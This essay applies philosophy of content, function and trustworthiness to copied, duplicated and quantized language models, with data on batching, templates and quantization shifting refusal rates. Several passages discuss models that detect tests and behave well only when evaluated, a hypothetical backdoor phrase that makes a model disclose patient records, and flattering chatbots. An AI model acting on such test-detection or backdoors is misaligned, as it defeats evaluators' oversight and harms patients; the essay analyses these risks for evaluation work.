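A model's sensitivity to a relation is a feature of its present processing, and researchers can investigate it by changing the model's internal activity. Williams describes an experiment in which Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) asked models for the capitals of countries. They found that at certain layers the model added a vector that turned an answer of "Poland" into "Warsaw". When they added the same vector while the model was processing other countries, it tended to turn "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu", although it had no effect in 37% of cases. The offset between a country and its capital is therefore a relation that the model's processing may use.

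The condition about tasks is harder to meet without looking at the past. Williams imagines that Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but few people hear about it and nobody retrains the model, which continues to answer "Warsaw". The model has failed if its task is to name capitals, but it has succeeded if its task is to predict the next word people are likely to write, because most people still write "Warsaw". A correspondence with the real capitals would explain success at naming capitals, while predicting the next word might require only a correspondence with patterns in text.

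Williams chooses between these descriptions by looking at the model's training and, like Coelho Mollo and Millière, concludes that fine-tuning on human ratings can give a model the task of answering truthfully. A model with only pretraining has the task of predicting text. On this account, what counts as success depends on training history, although the theory was supposed to need only present structure. Two models with identical weights could therefore have different tasks, and a correspondence that explained success for one might not explain it for the other.

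Williams concludes that having only text does not, in principle, prevent a language model from representing the world. Even a model with no fine-tuning might track countries' real capitals as a step towards predicting what people will write. To find out, researchers would need cases where the facts differ from the most common associations in text. For instance, people may well mention Sydney alongside Australia more often than they mention Canberra. An experimenter could shift the model's internal geometry towards the true country-capital pairs, or towards the pairs that most often occur together, and see which change improved its performance more. For a pretrained model, better performance would mean more probable text, and for a fine-tuned one it could mean more accurate answers.

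Chen and colleagues (2023) performed part of this experiment. When they shifted two models' internal activity for a city away from the values that matched its real coordinates, the models became much worse at naming the city's country. Shifting the activity towards the correct values helped only slightly. Williams finds this suggestive but notes that both models had only pretraining, so the researchers should have judged their answers by probability rather than truth. The researchers also did not test whether a correspondence with patterns in text would explain the results better. The experiment makes it plausible that the models use their spatial maps, but not that the maps represent places rather than how people write about places.

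Cummins faces a similar problem with targets. In his chess program, the target is the position after the moves because the program's design gives one routine the job of representing that position. A programmer wrote that routine, but nobody wrote the parts of a language model that track capitals or allergies, so something other than a designer's plan must give those parts their targets.

Cao instead proposes to define functions by present facts. She argues that the concept of representation we want is ahistorical, and that the forces or mechanisms behind selection matter rather than its history. Shea considers a similar idea and objects that most of what an organism could do is not like a force that continually holds something in place. The objection seems to apply to released language models too. Training steadily pushes a model's weights towards better answers, but developers normally freeze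 the weights before release, so this pressure stops.

### Functions with a short past

Shea combines present structure with history. In his theory, a state gets its content from a relation that the system exploits now, which may be a structural correspondence or a simple correlation. But the tasks that this relation helps to explain, which he calls "task functions", depend partly on the past. An outcome is a task function only if the system produces it robustly, in a range of circumstances and from a range of inputs. The system must also produce it because natural selection or learning from feedback favoured it, because it helped an organism to survive, or because someone designed the system to produce it.

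Shea lists design because people can build things for purposes that no feedback would favour. His example is a robot that finds a power source and uses the energy to blow itself up. He does not use design to explain where content ultimately comes from, since a designer's intentions already have content.

Shea illustrates why present behaviour is not enough by imagining an earthquake that happens to assemble a small machine in an engineer's workshop. The machine moves along a bench and stops at a certain point, until a random fault makes it stop somewhere else. Nothing about the machine determines whether it is now failing at its old task or succeeding at a new one. But if the first point had a power source and the machine had already recharged there, those visits help explain why it is still running, and stopping elsewhere is a failure.

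A device can also fail every time, as the deformed heart does. Shea mentions a guided missile that misrepresents its own position and always lands a kilometre north of its target. If a model's function were whatever it now does robustly, a model whose fault made it consistently omit allergies from its summaries would be performing its function perfectly.

In Shea's theory, a chance duplicate of an animal starts without the simple kinds of content the theory covers, but it begins to acquire them as soon as it learns from its surroundings. He finds this much easier to accept than the standard history-based view, on which a creature with no evolutionary history would still lack content after a long life of learning. He leaves open whether a duplicate human's conscious thoughts would have content from the start, because his theory covers only simpler, unconscious processes.

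A chance duplicate of a language model would probably take longer than the animal to acquire functions, because it is not an organism and its frozen weights do not learn from its conversations. It would acquire functions once somebody trained it further. On Shea's theory, it might also acquire them if people kept copying it because its answers were good, since he counts selection among things people pass on culturally. Either way, the relevant history could be as short as a few weeks and need not include the original model's training.

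### Functions that look forward

In *Functions*, Bigelow and Pargetter (1987) define functions without referring to the past. On their account, a feature of a living thing has a function if it makes the creature more likely to survive in its natural habitat. They compare having a function to being fragile. A glass is fragile because it would break if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Similarly, a bee's sting has a function because it would help the bee in certain situations, although most bees never use theirs.

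Bigelow and Pargetter imagine a world exactly like ours that came into existence by chance five minutes ago. On a history-based theory, no heart in that world would have the function of pumping blood. They find this implausible, and on their account hearts in both worlds have the same function. For artefacts, they suggest that a feature has a function if its effects make people likely to choose the artefact, whatever its original designer intended. On this view, a chance duplicate of a good medical model would have functions from the moment it appeared, because hospitals would choose it for its answers.

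This account would also give a function to a state that detects tests. If recognising a test makes a model behave well, and developers release models that behave well in tests, the state makes the model more likely to be released. The deployment functions in the previous section exclude such a state because it doesn't help nurses. But a forward-looking theory has to specify which future choices count, and a model's functions could differ depending on whether those are its evaluators' choices or its users'.

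Shea makes a similar complaint about forward-looking functions in general. Almost anything could be useful in some circumstances, as when the cartoon character Mr Magoo survives his blunders through lucky accidents. Unless the relevant circumstances are limited, there will be too many functions. Bigelow and Pargetter count only the natural habitat, but they accept that it is unclear when a new environment becomes natural. They also admit that their theory implies that one function of the heart's sound is to alert doctors, since doctors now use it to diagnose illness, which helps patients survive. They reply that the sound is an unavoidable by-product of pumping and that a more careful version of the theory might exclude it.

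The two sides also disagree about what functions should explain. Shea holds that a behaviour's function should help explain why an animal behaves that way, and that a future benefit cannot do this. *Function, fitness and disposition* (1995) similarly argues that Bigelow and Pargetter fail to address the explanatory problem that history-based theories were developed to solve. Bigelow and Pargetter want to be able to say that a feature survived because it had a function. This would be circular if having a function meant having survived because of its effects.

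Both kinds of explanation are useful in AI safety. An evaluator can explain why a model has a state that detects tests by looking at the model's training. To predict what that state will do next month, she needs to know its present effects, which would be the same in a duplicate of the model that arose by chance.

### Verdicts on the four cases

The table shows whether, under each theory, a second model's states mean the same as the original's. The structure-based column rests on the assumption that present facts can settle what a model's tasks are, which a forward-looking or deployment-based theory would allow.

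| | History-based theory | Structure-based theory |
|---|---|---|
| Deliberate copy | Yes, because it descends from the model that training shaped | Yes, because the same weights and software produce the same relations and roles |
| Chance duplicate | No, because its states have no functions at first and so no content | Yes, for the same reason as the deliberate copy |
| Distilled student | Not by descent, and its states may have the function of matching the teacher | Only if measurement shows that its states have matching relations and that it uses them in the same way |
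| Repeated run | Probably similar, as far as the recipe determines what training selects for | Only if measurement shows the same match |

For the student and the repeated run, researchers could use representational similarity analysis, which compares the distances between a model's internal vectors instead of the numbers in them. If one network's internal space is a rotated version of another's, every number in a vector may differ while all the distances between vectors stay the same, so comparing the numbers directly could miss a shared structure. Researchers could give both models the same 100 prompts, measure the distances between all 4,950 pairs of internal responses in each model, and check how closely the two sets of distances agree. Close agreement would show that the models share a structure. To show that both models use it, researchers would also have to alter the same relation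 in each one and see whether their answers changed in the same way.

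## Is being trustworthy itself a matter of history?

A hospital might use a theory of content to determine whether its model lied about a patient's allergy, but to decide whether to trust the model with the next patient, it also needs to know what trustworthiness requires. Philosophers disagree about whether trustworthiness depends on history.

The simplest account of trustworthiness is purely dispositional and leaves out history. On this account, a model is trustworthy at reading scans if it would read them correctly often enough in the conditions where people will use it. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) observe in *Keep trusting!* that an account of trust in purely epistemic terms can hardly distinguish trustworthy AI from AI that is merely reliable. A radiologist who only wants correct readings may not need that distinction. Anyone who wants to keep it has to require something beyond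 reliability, and that further requirement may involve history.

### Obligations that come from functions

Simion and Kelp (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence*, criticise policy documents for listing properties such as safety, fairness and explainability without explaining why those properties belong on the list. They explain trustworthiness as a strong disposition to meet one's obligations. George, for example, is trustworthy to collect the children from school if he has an obligation to collect them and a strong disposition to meet it. Machines don't make promises, but their functions set a standard for how they should work, so a diagnostic system should find tumours just as a heart should pump.

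An AI system is then maximally trustworthy at a task if its function obligates it to do that task and its disposition to meet that obligation is as strong as possible. Real systems fall short of this, and the closer they come, the more trustworthy they are. When someone calls a system trustworthy without naming a task, the conversation determines which tasks count and how close to the maximum the system must come.

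Simion and Kelp recognise two sources of functions. A design function comes from what the designer intended, even if the thing never worked. An etiological function, which earlier sections called the proper function, comes from a history of success. Both kinds depend on the past, so in this account a system's history determines what its job is. How well the system does that job depends on its disposition, which is a matter of its current computation alone.

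Simion and Kelp use a system's history to handle bad design. A cancer-detection system whose design makes it miss the most ordinary tumours would work exactly as designed, but nobody would call it trustworthy. On their account, cancer-detection systems continue to exist because they recognise tumours, so this one has an obligation to recognise them whatever its designer planned. When the function a system was designed for conflicts with the function it has from past success, the function from past success overrides the other.

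That rule could have unwelcome results for chatbots. Suppose chatbots sell because users enjoy being agreed with, but one developer designs hers to correct people's mistakes. If agreeing is what keeps chatbots in existence, it is their etiological function, and the honest chatbot malfunctions. Simion and Kelp could reply that flattery doesn't really benefit anyone, but it does benefit the companies that sell it. They mostly have in mind designs that serve an agreed end poorly, and the rule is more plausible if it covers only those.

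### Trustworthy at what?

Carter (2023), in *Simion and Kelp on trustworthy AI*, accepts the account for systems whose function is to represent something accurately, such as cancer detectors. Most AI systems have other functions. DeepMind's AlphaCode is meant to write useful programs, and YouTube's recommender is meant to keep people watching. If practical functions like these count, the recommender is maximally trustworthy as long as people keep watching, although it is a known source of conspiracy videos. If only representational functions count, the account classes the recommender as untrustworthy, along with AlphaCode and most other AI systems, including many that nobody has reason to distrust.

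Kelp and Simion (2024) reply in *Trustworthy AI* that practical functions count. They say the recommender is trustworthy at keeping people watching but not at preventing conspiracy theories, which is not part of its function. Similarly, a man who swiftly carries out the killings his boss orders is a trustworthy gang member.

The philosopher Rune Nyrup makes the same objection using systems that reliably perform a function that works against the people who rely on them. Suppose a clinic installs a model built to persuade patients to buy scans they don't need, and it succeeds every time. On Simion and Kelp's account, the model is a trustworthy seller of scans. But a patient who hears the clinic call the model "trustworthy" won't take the word to mean that it reliably sells scans.

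As Kelp and Simion describe Nyrup's alternative, an AI system's obligations come from the norms that should govern the social practice it takes part in. A model that helps diagnose patients would owe them what good diagnosis requires, whatever its seller wanted. Kelp and Simion object that machines have replaced people in factories without becoming subject to moral norms. They hold that morality governs our use of the recommender, and may forbid it, but doesn't affect how trustworthy the recommender is.

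This is consistent, but it means that a developer who reports that a model is trustworthy tells patients very little until she names the task. If she names "protecting patients' interests", the model needs the function of protecting them, which she can give it by designing it for that purpose. The historical part of the account is therefore easy to satisfy for any deliberately built model. It is harder to give the model a strong enough disposition, which is a fact about the model now.

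### Why would a function create an obligation?

Choi, in *The Trustworthiness of AI*, imagines two navigation devices, A and B, that are equally disposed to guide drivers, though only A has an obligation to. Choi thinks B is at least as trustworthy, and perhaps more so, because it does more than it has to.

Kelp and Simion reply that, on the most common view of acts beyond the call of duty, such acts still rest on some kind of obligation. They also compare two nurseries with identical records, one of which gives the children a sticker at the end of the week. Parents may prefer the one with stickers, but it is no more trustworthy than the other. Neither answer deals with device B. Guiding drivers is B's whole task, not a small extra like the sticker. And if B has an obligation, it can't come from a function, because on their account a device with that function would have had the obligation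 from the start.

Choi also imagines a woman whom a bioengineer created with a mind devoted to navigating vehicles, and who has survived because she is good at it. She seems to have both kinds of function but no obligation to navigate, which raises the question of why a satnav would have one. Kelp and Simion reply that a function requires a thing to do its job only when it is working normally in normal conditions, so a satnav that nobody installs violates no obligation. This reply limits the satnav's obligation but doesn't explain why the satnav's origin creates one when the woman's does not. Perhaps saying that a satnav "should" navigate well means only that a satnav that gets drivers lost is a bad one. The function would then provide a standard for grading the device, which is much weaker than an ordinary obligation.

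### Goodwill, character and commitments

Older accounts explain trustworthiness by a person's motives or character. Annette Baier holds that a trustworthy person meets her commitments out of goodwill towards whoever trusts her. Nancy Potter holds that trustworthiness is a virtue, and that we can count on someone who has it "as a matter of the sort of person he or she is". Simion and Kelp reject both accounts for AI because self-driving cars can be more or less trustworthy even if they have no will or character.

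According to Kelp and Simion, Fei Song argues that current AI can at most be reliable, but that we can trust the network of people and machines around it if the people have goodwill and the machines are reliable. Kelp and Simion reply that a network can treat some groups unjustly even when everyone in it means well.

Song also objects that Simion and Kelp's account would allow an AI to betray us. Simion and Kelp are willing to accept this, and borrow an example from the philosopher Katherine Hawley. If a colleague brings spare sandwiches every day, you can predict that he will bring them tomorrow, but you have no right to feel betrayed if he doesn't. Betrayal requires an expectation that rests on a norm, and they think an AI's function supplies such a norm.

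If trustworthiness consists in goodwill or good character, it doesn't depend directly on the past, because goodwill is a present motive and character is a present disposition. It could still depend on the past indirectly. Goodwill towards a patient has to be about the patient, and on a history-based theory of content, nothing in a model is about anything unless selection or learning made it so.

Hawley's account refers to the past. She holds that being trustworthy means avoiding unfulfilled commitments, whatever one's motives. If you promised yesterday to collect a child, you have a commitment today that an exact duplicate of you, formed overnight, would lack. Simion and Kelp object that on this account a self-driving car that never accepted a destination would be perfectly trustworthy.

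### Sweet Sally

Philosophers have also asked, mainly in work on moral responsibility, whether a character counts as someone's own if another person put it there.

*Manipulation Cases in Free Will and Moral Responsibility, Part 1*, by De Marco and Cyr, quotes at length Alfred Mele's best-known example, which compares two killers, Chuck and Sally. When Chuck was much younger, he enjoyed torturing animals, but part of him was against it. He freely set out to become wholehearted about his cruelty and succeeded, and now he kills a homeless man. Sally is one of the kindest people on Earth and cannot even form a desire to hurt anyone badly. One night while she sleeps, a team of psychologists erases her values and implants Chuck's, leaving her memories intact. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour George. The desire surprises her, but she reflects and finds that it fits her values perfectly,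 and that afternoon she kills him. Many people judge that Chuck is responsible for his killing and that Sally is not responsible for hers, although they have similar values and similar powers of reasoning when they act.

Harry Frankfurt's structural view implies that Sally is responsible. He holds that if someone acts on a desire that he wholeheartedly supports and that fits with the rest of his mind, "it really does not matter how he got that way". *Moral Responsibility, Manipulation Arguments, and History* (2012) argues that critics have not discredited views of this kind. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Manipulated Agents*, Mele's book on these cases, suggests that Frankfurt could say the manipulated Sally does not really identify with her desire. But if she fails to identify with it only because of how she acquired it, Frankfurt would be accepting that history matters.

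John Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold that an agent is responsible for an action only if it comes from a mechanism she has made her own by taking responsibility for that mechanism. To do this, she must see herself as someone whose choices have effects in the world, and as a fair target for reactions such as gratitude and resentment. She must also have based these beliefs on her evidence in an appropriate way, and this last condition makes responsibility depend on her past.

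Mele (2025), in *Moral Responsibility*, requires only that a responsible agent lack a certain kind of past. Sally is not responsible for killing George because manipulators, without her consent, replaced values that she was responsible for and that ruled out even wanting to kill. Any ability she now has to refrain comes from the new values alone. Someone with no past has had no values replaced, so Mele's condition would not excuse him.

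### What she is now, or who must answer for it?

We may excuse Sally only because we blame the psychologists instead. De Marco and Cyr test this with a variation. Natalie is as kind as Sally was until a freak electromagnetic storm changes her values in the same way overnight, and she too kills her neighbour. If Natalie also seems not to be responsible, the presence of a manipulator can't fully explain why we excuse Sally.

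*On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases* (De Marco and Cyr, 2024) discusses "bypassing" views, which explain both cases by the fact that the change bypassed the woman's ability to assess and revise her own values. These views can't explain another of Mele's cases, in which the goddess Diana designs a fertilised egg so that the man it becomes, Ernie, will perform a certain act 30 years later. Nothing bypasses Ernie's abilities as he grows up, yet many people think he is less responsible than an otherwise identical man whom nobody designed, which suggests that the manipulator matters.

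Experiments also find effects of both kinds. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, gave participants stories in which one event leads someone to cause a death. In one story, a tourist drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperate to kill, and he deliberately knocks over another man, who dies. In another version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman knocks the man over to avoid being scalded. Participants rated how much they agreed that each character was morally responsible, and they gave lower ratings to characters who had been manipulated.

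Six further experiments separately tested features of the manipulator's role, such as whether he foresaw or intended the result. Bypassing the other person's mental states reduced judged responsibility the most. But the manipulator always intended the bypassing, so these experiments did not test a case like Natalie's. An earlier study by Feltz, cited by Murray and Lombrozo, came closer. It found that a brain tumour lowered judged responsibility less than a deliberate manipulator did.

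People's judgements therefore seem to depend on how the change happened and who caused it, neither of which is a fact about what Sally is like on the afternoon of the killing. To see whether the intuition also applies to trustworthiness, imagine another neighbour deciding whether to let Sally look after his children the next day. If he knows that she has Chuck's values, he will refuse, whether psychologists or a storm put them there, because a history that may excuse what she did doesn't make her any safer.

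Mele also imagines the reverse, in which the psychologists give Chuck Sally's old values and he begins doing charitable deeds. Many people would give him no credit for them. The neighbour might also hesitate to leave his children with the new Chuck. If he hesitates because the change may be incomplete or may not last, he is using Chuck's past as evidence, and it would stop mattering if he knew exactly how Chuck would behave. If he would still hesitate then, he must think that being trustworthy includes having earned one's good character. This view is possible, but someone deciding whether a model is safe to use has little reason to adopt it.

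Suppose someone takes a well-behaved language model and trains it to deceive patients. Mele's condition would not excuse the model as it excuses Sally, because the model was never responsible for its earlier values. Young children are a closer comparison. Mele is inclined to excuse a kind little boy who wakes up with a bully's values, even though the boy was not yet responsible for the values he lost. Michael McKenna replies that a small child's first values are a matter of luck however he gets them. If so, this should apply at least as much to a model, whose developers chose both its first values and its later ones.

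### A well-behaved duplicate that nobody made

The table shows what each account implies about a chance duplicate of a well-behaved medical model on the duplicate's first day. The last three rows assume that the original could be responsible for what it does, which is doubtful for current models.

| Account | What the past contributes | The duplicate on its first day |
|---|---|---|
| Reliability alone | Nothing | As trustworthy as the original |
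| Simion and Kelp | The function that creates the obligation | Not trustworthy, because it has no function |
| Hawley | The commitments made | Trustworthy by default, because it has no commitments to break |
| Goodwill or character | Nothing directly, but perhaps the content of its motives | The same as the original, if present structure fixes content |
| Frankfurt | Nothing | As responsible as the original |
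| Fischer and Ravizza | Beliefs about itself, based on evidence | Not responsible at first |
| Mele | Only grounds for an excuse | No excuse, but no verdict that it is responsible |

Mele imagines "minutelings", cloned bodies that technicians keep unconscious for years before giving them the complete psychology of a normal adult. Each wakes, makes one morally important decision and dies within a minute. Mele says he is agnostic about whether a minuteling is responsible for its decision. He suggests such stories are hard to judge because they combine a child's first responsible act, which is usually trivial, with the kind of grave decision that only adults face.

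Simion and Kelp hold that the recommender is trivially not disposed to meet the obligation to prevent conspiracy theories, because it has no function of preventing them. By the same reasoning, a duplicate with no functions, which is almost exactly Choi's device B, is not trustworthy at reading patient files, even if it never makes a mistake.

If a hospital then used the duplicate successfully for a year and kept it for that reason, the duplicate could acquire an etiological function and so become trustworthy, even though its weights hadn't changed. On Nyrup's alternative, it would have obligations as soon as it began helping with diagnoses. But the hospital has to decide whether to rely on the duplicate before first using it, and how well the duplicate will read the files doesn't depend on which account is right.

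## Does an exact copy of the weights inherit the evidence?

A hospital that has copied a tested model's file can apply the original's test results to its copy because the two files contain the same numbers. The copy also descends from the original, but the hospital doesn't need that as a further reason, since a model's past can affect its behaviour only through things that are present when it runs.

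### When the past has nothing to add

Let W stand for a model's weights and B for something the model might do, such as showing a patient's record to a stranger. Let X stand for the input together with the running conditions, which include the software, the hardware, the settings, and any tools or stored notes the model can use. H is the model's history. Present computation screens off history if

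P(B | W, X, H) = P(B | W, X).

Someone who had fully accounted for the weights and the running conditions would then give B the same probability whether or not she knew how the model got those weights.

The equation holds because a computer runs a model by multiplying and adding numbers from the weights and the input, without using the training records. Training can therefore affect the model's answers only through the weights. Some uncertainty remains even when W and X are fixed, because the software draws each token at random. But if the weights and the input give "Sorry" a probability of 0.7, that probability is the same whatever the model's training history.

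Suppose that 1% of models with well-documented training have a certain flaw, compared with 20% of models of unknown origin. When a stranger asks for a record, a flawed model discloses it 10% of the time and a sound model never does. Someone who could recognise the flaw in the weights would expect a flawed model to disclose the record 10% of the time, wherever it came from. Without that ability, they would have to rely on the model's history, and would put the chance of disclosure at 0.1% for a documented model and twenty times higher, at 2%, for one of unknown origin.

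The output depends on the input, X, as well as the weights, W. Suppose an engineer secretly trained a model to show records whenever it reads a certain phrase. An observer who understood the weights perfectly would know what the phrase does, but not whether anyone would ever type it. If she learned that the engineer now works at the hospital, she would think it more likely that someone would. The history would help her predict the input, but it would add nothing once she knew the input.

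Nobody knows a large model well enough to ignore its history. An engineer who has the weights can run the model to see how it responds to any one prompt, but she can't test every prompt. If the vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, there are 10^100 possible prompts of just 20 tokens, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The weights determine the model's probabilities for all of these prompts, but she has to guess how it responds to most of them, and she can guess better if she knows how training produced the weights.

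### Evidence about a list of numbers

Training records are therefore evidence about the weights. If they show that a company removed every task that rewarded guessing passwords, some settings of the weights become more likely and others less. This conclusion is about the weights, so it applies to anything with the same weights.

Suppose a clerk calculates a table of logarithms and a colleague checks every entry. Their care is a reason to believe the digits. If somebody rolled dice and happened to produce the same digits, the new table would be exactly as accurate as the old one. The clerk's and colleague's care would also be a reason to believe the new table, even though they had no part in making it, because their work is evidence about the digits, which are the same in both tables.

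Whatever a model's training records and test results show about its weights is also true of a chance duplicate, although nobody trained or tested the duplicate. But we can apply this evidence to the duplicate only if we know that the weights match. A reader commenting on the blog post *Teleosemantics & Swampman* points out that a person who came together by chance would most likely report nonsensical memories. Someone who knew only that a model had arisen by chance should likewise expect gibberish from it, until she compared its file with the original's and found that they matched. Engineers usually make this comparison using hashes, short codes computed from each file that will almost certainly differ if even one weight does.

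### What would the duplicate lack?

History-based theories of content imply that the duplicate's states would mean nothing at first. On Simion and Kelp's account, the duplicate would have no function, so it could not be trustworthy. Both conclusions are compatible with the equation as long as B describes what a model writes and does. If B were "the model lies about an allergy", a history-based theory would make the equation false, because only the original could lie. But in both cases the nurse would read the same false sentence and the patient would receive penicillin.

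Findings about the model's internals also apply to the duplicate, with some rewording. Suppose an evaluator has reported that a pattern of activity in the original represents "this is a test". On a history-based theory of representation, she cannot say this about the duplicate, but she can still report that the pattern appears in 98% of tests and that the model discloses more records when she suppresses the pattern. Those claims are about weights and running conditions, so they are also true of the duplicate, and they are what she would use to predict its behaviour.

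In *Teleosemantics & Swampman*, the author is mostly willing to accept that Swampman's thoughts would at first be about nothing, because the case depends on a miracle and "doesn't seem important for AI safety". If present structure were enough for meaning, gas molecules that happened to spell "1+1=2" would mean something. A hospital with a duplicate of an AI system can leave open whether meaning depends on history, because both views predict the same answers from the duplicate.

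A missing history could still make a practical difference if it meant that nobody took responsibility for the model. A stolen copy, which is a much more realistic case than a chance duplicate, has the original's training history, so its states have the same content even on a history-based theory. But the company that trained it has promised nothing to whoever buys it from the thief, and won't warn them of any flaws it discovers. The buyers of a chance duplicate would be in the same position. The lack of a responsible supplier doesn't change how likely the model is to misread the next patient's file, but a hospital has good reason to care about it and could partly make up for it by taking on the supplier's duties itself.

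### What a passed test is worth

The hospital does need to know how much its evidence supports, and here a model's history can matter more than a test result. Take the flaw from the earlier example, which affects 1% of documented models and 20% of models of unknown origin. Suppose a test passes every sound model but also half of the flawed ones. Bayes' rule gives the probability that a model has the flaw, F, given that it passed:

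P(F | pass) = P(pass | F) P(F) / [P(pass | F) P(F) + P(pass | not F) P(not F)].

For a documented model, this probability is (0.5 × 0.01) / (0.5 × 0.01 + 1 × 0.99), or about 0.5%. For a model of unknown origin, it is (0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 1 × 0.8), or about 11%.

| | Documented training | Unknown origin |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed models | 100 | 2,000 |
| Flawed models that pass | 50 | 1,000 |
| Sound models that pass | 9,900 | 8,000 |
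| Flawed share of the models that pass | 50 of 9,950, or 0.5% | 1,000 of 9,000, or 11% |

Passing the same test therefore leaves the model of unknown origin about 22 times as likely to have the flaw. To bring its chance of a flaw below 0.5%, that model would have to pass six such tests, assuming that each one catches half of the flawed models that passed the tests before it. This is often a bad assumption. If the flaw includes recognising tests and behaving well in them, a flawed model passes every time, and the chance of a flaw stays at 20% however many tests the model passes. Training records are most valuable in such cases because they may reveal a flaw that testing misses.

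Suppose a hospital engineer finds a model on an unlabelled disk and it passes the test. She should put the chance of a flaw at 11%. If she then discovers that its hash matches that of the documented model, she should lower the chance to 0.5%, even though she still doesn't know how the file got onto the disk. Conversely, if she learned that somebody had forged the training records, she should raise the chance of a flaw for every copy, even though the weights hadn't changed.

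Exact copies of a model share its flaws. If 1,000 hospitals each used a different model with an independent 0.5% chance of a flaw, we would expect about five flawed models, and there would almost certainly be at least one. If all 1,000 used copies of a single documented model with the same chance of a flaw, there would be a 99.5% chance that none had the flaw and a 0.5% chance that all of them did. Repeating the same test at every hospital would add almost no evidence, because every hospital would be testing the same weights.

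The percentages in this example are invented, and nobody has real ones. To estimate the 1%, someone would need to examine many models with documented training and count the flawed ones, including those whose flaws no test had found. In practice, a prior like this is a judgement about how good a developer's methods are, and two competent evaluators' estimates could easily differ by a factor of ten.

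### Rounding and shared servers

H drops out of the equation, but X remains. A laboratory's tests show how W behaves under the laboratory's conditions, but the hospital will run its copy under different conditions, and even the arithmetic may differ.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a calculator keeps three significant digits and we add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it starts with 1,000 and 4, it rounds 1,004 to 1,000, and adding the other 4 gives 1,000 again. If it starts with the two 4s, it adds 8 to 1,000 and rounds 1,008 to 1,010.

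A language model's computation contains billions of such additions. To save time, servers process several users' requests together in a batch, and the software may add in a different order when the batch size changes. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) reports an experiment on a single processor with fixed weights, in which running prompts in batches of 50 instead of alone changed the most probable next token for 1.0% of them. The paper concludes that an evaluation that runs prompts one at a time and a service that batches them are "measuring slightly different models".

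These changes are hard to predict. In *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026), an 8-billion-weight model always chose its most probable token, without random sampling. Running a prompt in a batch of eight identical copies changed the answer from the 58th token onward, but batches of 32 and 128 gave the same answer as the prompt run alone. When the experimenters repeated the comparison, that model gave the same answer at every batch size, while another model gave two different answers.

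*A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured how often batching changes whether a model refuses a request. In a first test of three small models, automatic scoring suggested that batch conditions changed the verdict on 0.51% of safety prompts, compared with 0.14% of ordinary test questions. A manual review of 63 apparent changes found that only 17 were real. Many of the others were refusals in different words. The corrected rate was about 0.16%.

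When Kadadekar extended the test to 15 models, safety prompts no longer showed more changes than other prompts. The rate of change ranged from zero to 2.39% across models. Of the changes, 159 were from compliance to refusal and 81 were the reverse. The best predictor of a model's rate was how often batching changed its output in general. Kadadekar also reran 55 prompts whose verdicts had changed in the first test. Standard software reproduced 22 of the changes, while software that keeps the order of addition the same for every batch size reproduced none. This is good evidence that rounding caused them.

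Such software does not remove every difference. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) explains that splitting a model across a different number of processors can still change its output. According to *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026), the total rounding difference is roughly the sum of the differences from separate sources, such as processor type and low-level code.

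Changes this rare make little difference to a finding that a model refuses 97% of harmful requests, but they matter more to a claim that it never does something. A model that is almost evenly balanced between refusing and complying with a request could refuse it in every laboratory test and still comply on a busy afternoon at the hospital.

### Software that prepares the prompt

Before a question reaches a model, software wraps it in a template that marks who is speaking and may add instructions. If two programs use different templates, the same weights receive different inputs. *What We Observe as LLM Behavior Can Be a Side-effect of Inference Backend* (Masoudian, Elchafei and colleagues, 2026) compares how three models, each with roughly a billion weights, scored on six benchmarks when run in five popular programs. The benchmarks included tests of truthfulness and social bias.

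Even without random draws, the choice of program changed some scores. The model from Meta's Llama family was the most sensitive. Adding LangChain, a program that formats prompts, moved its scores by 4.9 percentage points on average, although the weights and the code that ran them were the same. The same change moved the scores of Google's Gemma model by only 0.2 points. Another program, Ollama, moved the Llama model's scores by 5.5 points, but it uses a converted weights file, which may explain part of the difference.

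Average scores hide much of the change, because a newly correct answer cancels out a newly wrong one. Masoudian and colleagues found that, in the most extreme settings, the Llama model's verdicts differed from the baseline on 40% of the questions in a truthfulness test and 48% of the items in a test of stereotypes. These figures include runs in which each program used its own default settings, which vary widely. One program stops an answer after 16 tokens, and another sets no limit. With a 16-token limit, a model that had learned to end its medical answers with a warning might be cut off before giving it.

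A hospital can avoid much of this by using the laboratory's template and settings. Masoudian and colleagues recommend that evaluators publish the program, its version and the full configuration so that others can use the same setup. But a test report that names only the model leaves out part of X that can change the answers to a large share of questions, at least for small models.

### Fewer bits for each weight

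Hospitals often have less powerful computers than the laboratories that train models. A model with 70 billion weights takes up 140 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, but only 35 gigabytes at four bits. Rounding the weights to fewer bits is called quantization. It is a drastic change, since a 16-bit number can take 65,536 values and a four-bit number only 16.

Quantizing a model rounds its weights, so the result is not an exact copy, though people often treat it as one. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) notes that software often transforms a model just before running it, and that the resulting model behaves differently numerically "under the same nominal identity". If the software rounds the weights as it loads the file, the hospital's file will match the laboratory's, but the weights in use will be different.

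Developers commonly check a quantized model by seeing whether it still writes well. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) tested whether this is enough, using 51 combinations of model and precision. The quality scores mainly measured how closely the model's text matched reference answers, and a separate test measured how often it refused harmful requests. In nine combinations, quality stayed within two points of the original or improved, while refusals fell by at least ten points.

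Seven of the nine used GPTQ or AWQ, two popular methods of rounding weights to four bits. The table shows the four that used GPTQ, with changes in percentage points.

| Model | Change in quality score | Change in refusal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion weights | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Phi-2, 2.7 billion | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | −0.3 | −12.3 |

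Among these four models, the larger ones lost less. This suggests that the largest commercial models might lose even less, but four models from three families are weak evidence for that. The number of bits per weight doesn't fully predict the effect either. Formats with roughly five to eight bits changed refusal rates by less than three points, as scored by another AI model, but so did one of the four-bit formats.

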